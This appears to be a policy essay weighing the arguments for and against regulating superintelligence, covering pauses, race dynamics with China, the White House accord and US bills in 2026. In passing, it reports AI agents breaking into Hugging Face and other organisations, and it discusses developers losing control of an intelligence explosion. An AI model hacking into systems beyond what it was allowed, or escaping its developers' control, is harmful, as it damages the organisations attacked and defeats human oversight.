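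That lack of history leads Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor to argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. The political scientist James Fearon goes further and asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are right, but this shows only that the chance of extinction may not be small. Narayanan and Kapoor's point still counts against any policy that would be worthwhile if that chance were 10% but disastrous if it were 1%, since nobody can tell the two apart with much confidence.

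### Present harms

Another objection is that talk of superintelligence distracts people from harms AI already enables, such as fraud and biased decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Participants who read about existential risk from AI worried more about catastrophe but no less about present harms, which remained their greater worry.

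That result is about public concern, but legislators' time is more limited. A committee that works on recursive self-improvement has less time for other issues. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists what Democrats have promised to investigate once they control Congress in January, including chip exports, data centres, government surveillance, Elon Musk's businesses and the White House's links with the industry, all of which will compete with superintelligence for legislators' time.

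The conflict is smaller for measures that address both current harms and the risks of superintelligence. Even if no one ever builds a superintelligence, a rule requiring companies to report incidents promptly would have helped Australia's Medicare, which OpenAI told about a break-in 83 days late, while a treaty limiting the training of future models would not.

### Slow adoption and the case for resilience

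In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the products built with them and the use of those products. Use spreads only as fast as organisations can change. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers before motors gave them much advantage over steam engines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, which would give governments decades to respond.

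They therefore prefer building resilience to trying to control who can build powerful AI. Resilience here means the ability to absorb and recover from many kinds of harm. Keeping the technology in a few hands would require intrusive enforcement, and a single failure among those few could affect everyone. They also want policies that do some good, or at least little harm, if their view of AI turns out to be wrong.

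Their account of adoption is persuasive about hospitals and law firms. Chan and colleagues concede much of it, agreeing that a superhuman AI would still have to wait for scientific experiments, supply chains and permits. But the argument explains little about what happens inside an AI company, which can use a model for research the day it develops it, without redesigning a factory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no customers, and OpenAI had not released the main model behind the attack.

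The two sides support many of the same policies, such as better vaccine production and stronger computer security. Narayanan and Kapoor favor these measures for resilience, while Chan and colleagues see them as preparation for an intelligence explosion. They disagree about restrictions on AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would do real harm if AI is a normal technology, but Chan and colleagues think governments should at least have them ready.

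### Rules that protect the leaders

Regulation tends to cost small companies more in proportion to their size. A $10 million audit is about 0.015% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million a year. A pause could be worse for competition, because it would keep the leading company ahead.

Legislators can reduce the first problem by exempting small developers. The Frontier Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would base its audit requirements on a company's revenue and resources. Exemptions would not prevent favouritism, however. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with a badly designed power to slow research could use it on every company except the one it favours. That seems a realistic worry wherever officials have wide discretion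 and companies can lobby them directly, which is a reason to specify in law when the power can be used.

Donald Trump has made nearly the opposite complaint. WLRN reports that on 14 September he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Rules that ruined the leading companies couldn't also protect them from competitors, so if Trump is right, the executives are less likely to be asking for regulation only to keep rivals out.

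### Provoking a race

Telling governments that superintelligence is close and would bring enormous power might make them hurry to get it first. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in such a race. The United States might lose it. Fear that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might start a war, perhaps over Taiwan, whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Developers in a hurry might lose control of what they built, in which case neither country would win.

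They blame this more on talk of a race than on warnings about safety. They argue that China does not obviously behave as if it were racing to superintelligence, but that it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. American policy has been inconsistent too. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 AI chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. A government would be unlikely to plan such sales if it believed it was racing China for world domination.

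The distinction between the two kinds of talk is sound in principle, because a promise that superintelligence would win wars gives people a reason to build it first, while a warning that nobody could control it does not. But listeners may confuse the two, since both begin with the claim that superintelligence is near. Rendall and colleagues also concede that disbelief has an advantage, because politicians who think superintelligence is science fiction are unlikely to start a war to stop a rival from building it.

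Some people accept that superintelligence could be uncontrollable but think their own country should race to build it anyway. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to slow down at the critical moment and work on safety. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, many of them Chinese, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is the size of the lead, it would allow at most four months of extra safety work.

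The same figure weakens the case for the United States pausing alone, because a one-year pause would last three times as long as its lead. Followers might slow down once they had nothing new to copy, but a government could not count on it. A long pause therefore needs China's agreement and a way to verify that both sides are complying, and nobody has yet built a way to do that. Rendall and colleagues doubt that even a verified ban could last forever, because better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They think joint safety research might succeed where controls fail.

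### Measures for any forecast, and measures for a short one

How much a measure depends on the forecast varies a great deal:

| Measure | Worth having if superintelligence is decades away? |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Yes. Existing models have already broken into real organisations |
| Isolated networks for testing AI agents | Yes, for the same reason |
| Faster vaccine production and better cyber defence | Yes. Pandemics and hackers don't need AI |
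| Audits of how much AI speeds up research | Partly. Auditors would also learn about security, but measuring acceleration has few other uses |
| Tools to verify an international agreement | Only as insurance. They take years to develop, and nobody may ever need them |
| A pause in training advanced models | No. The cost begins at once, and the time it buys may come decades too early |

The case for a pause depends on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive soon, because preparation done during the pause has to apply to the systems that eventually become superintelligent. During a year-long pause in 2027, safety researchers would study the models of 2027, and much of what they learned might be useless for a superintelligence that arrived in 2050. The companies would also have paid for data centres that sat idle for a year.

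The case for a pause must also account for the benefits it would delay. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, postponing it by a year would result in about six million more deaths. But the world has more than eight billion people, so a one-year pause that reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points would save more lives than it lost, even counting only people alive today.

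Both sides of that comparison apply only if superintelligence is coming, so the probability of its arrival cancels out. People pay the economic cost of a pause whether or not superintelligence is coming, so the probability still matters when weighing that cost. The comparison also assumes that a pause reduces the risk. If less careful developers used the year to overtake more careful ones, the risk could rise, and more people would die from both the delay and the added risk.

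Legislators could avoid part of the dilemma by passing requirements that take effect automatically when warning signs appear, as Bengio and colleagues proposed. These impose little burden if the signs never appear, and passing them now gets the slow work of legislation done before an emergency. But it is difficult to choose a sign that inspectors can recognise in time. Anthropic set itself a threshold of this kind, and outside experts could not agree on whether the company had crossed it. Under the original Frontier Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". By the time officials could prove that a risk was imminent, suspension might come too late. A lower trigger would cause more false alarms, but an unnecessary delay of a few weeks does far less harm than a year's pause.

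### What governments have done in the name of superintelligence

The US Congress was discussing superintelligence well before the incidents of 2026. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House hearing in June 2025 at which Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats the country faced. In early December 2026, federal law still did not restrict anyone from building it.

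The most prominent federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised four layers of oversight:

- internal controls on what its models can do, including whether they hack into other systems
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator
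- an independent committee of the board

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. Microsoft, which has a superintelligence team, did not sign the agreement.

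The accord does at least have deadlines now. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports what officials and the companies agreed when they met on 3 December. By 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they will aim to have held a first board committee meeting on compliance. These deadlines are short compared with those in the EU's AI Act. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder for them to learn what the auditor found unless the company publishes it.

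Despite its title, the accord covers the AI that companies train and sell today, because Trump changed the government's term for AI on the same day. His executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, under which "Super Intelligence" means whatever US law already counts as artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, such as a program that recommends films.

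According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress to put into law. If Congress adopted the order's definition, American law would have no separate word for a system that far exceeds the best humans. Anyone who counted official documents with "super intelligence" in the title would also greatly overestimate how much the government was doing about such systems.

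Two new bodies have the term "superintelligence" in their names. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of one of them, the Super Intelligence Force. The force's task is to coordinate federal work so that America keeps its lead, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, religious organisations and others.

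The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force will coordinate cases against foreign states, criminals and others who misuse AI, and will advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Slowing AI companies down is not its stated purpose.

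Trump said in September that keeping AI in check required only a smart president. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, was milder, saying that Congress can't rush AI legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the administration's terms for the companies as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

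After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for sharing information about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Another exchange is due by November. Incident sharing is one of the confidence-building measures that Chan and colleagues recommend, and it is useful under any forecast. As announced, though, the dialogue does not commit either country to limit what its companies build.

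Some binding rules exist, but they don't mention superintelligence. The EU can enforce its rules for general-purpose models, California has a transparency law for the most advanced AI, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. An intelligence explosion would begin in companies' own research, but Chan and colleagues find that the current reporting rules either do not properly cover the AI used for that research or do not specify what to report.

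### Bills before the new Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September. It would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the bill calls a "corporate death penalty", according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

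The bill's definition is broader than Bostrom's because it covers any system that surpasses people, even slightly. Much of what forecasters call AGI would be illegal. The accompanying pause is broader still. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. The Standard gives the House bill's threshold as 10²⁵ computing operations, which GPT-4 probably passed in 2023. A company might therefore be unable to retrain an existing product to fix a fault. The pause also has no end date, so a president could prolong it by leaving posts empty or end it early by rushing the rules.

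Neither chamber had voted on the bill by early November, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its supporters can reintroduce it in the next Congress, which will be friendlier. Democrats won the midterm elections and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1".

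The Frontier Act has better prospects. Trahan is rewriting it, so far without Obernolte's agreement, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, which are close to Chan and colleagues' first priority. It would also leave stricter state laws in place. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation.

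Even so, the Democrats can't pass such a law alone. They are four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate to override him. A binding federal law before January 2029 therefore needs a good number of Republican votes, or Trump's signature. If Congress had to wait for the next president, and enforcement then took two years, as it did in the EU, the first federal rules wouldn't bind the companies until 2031.
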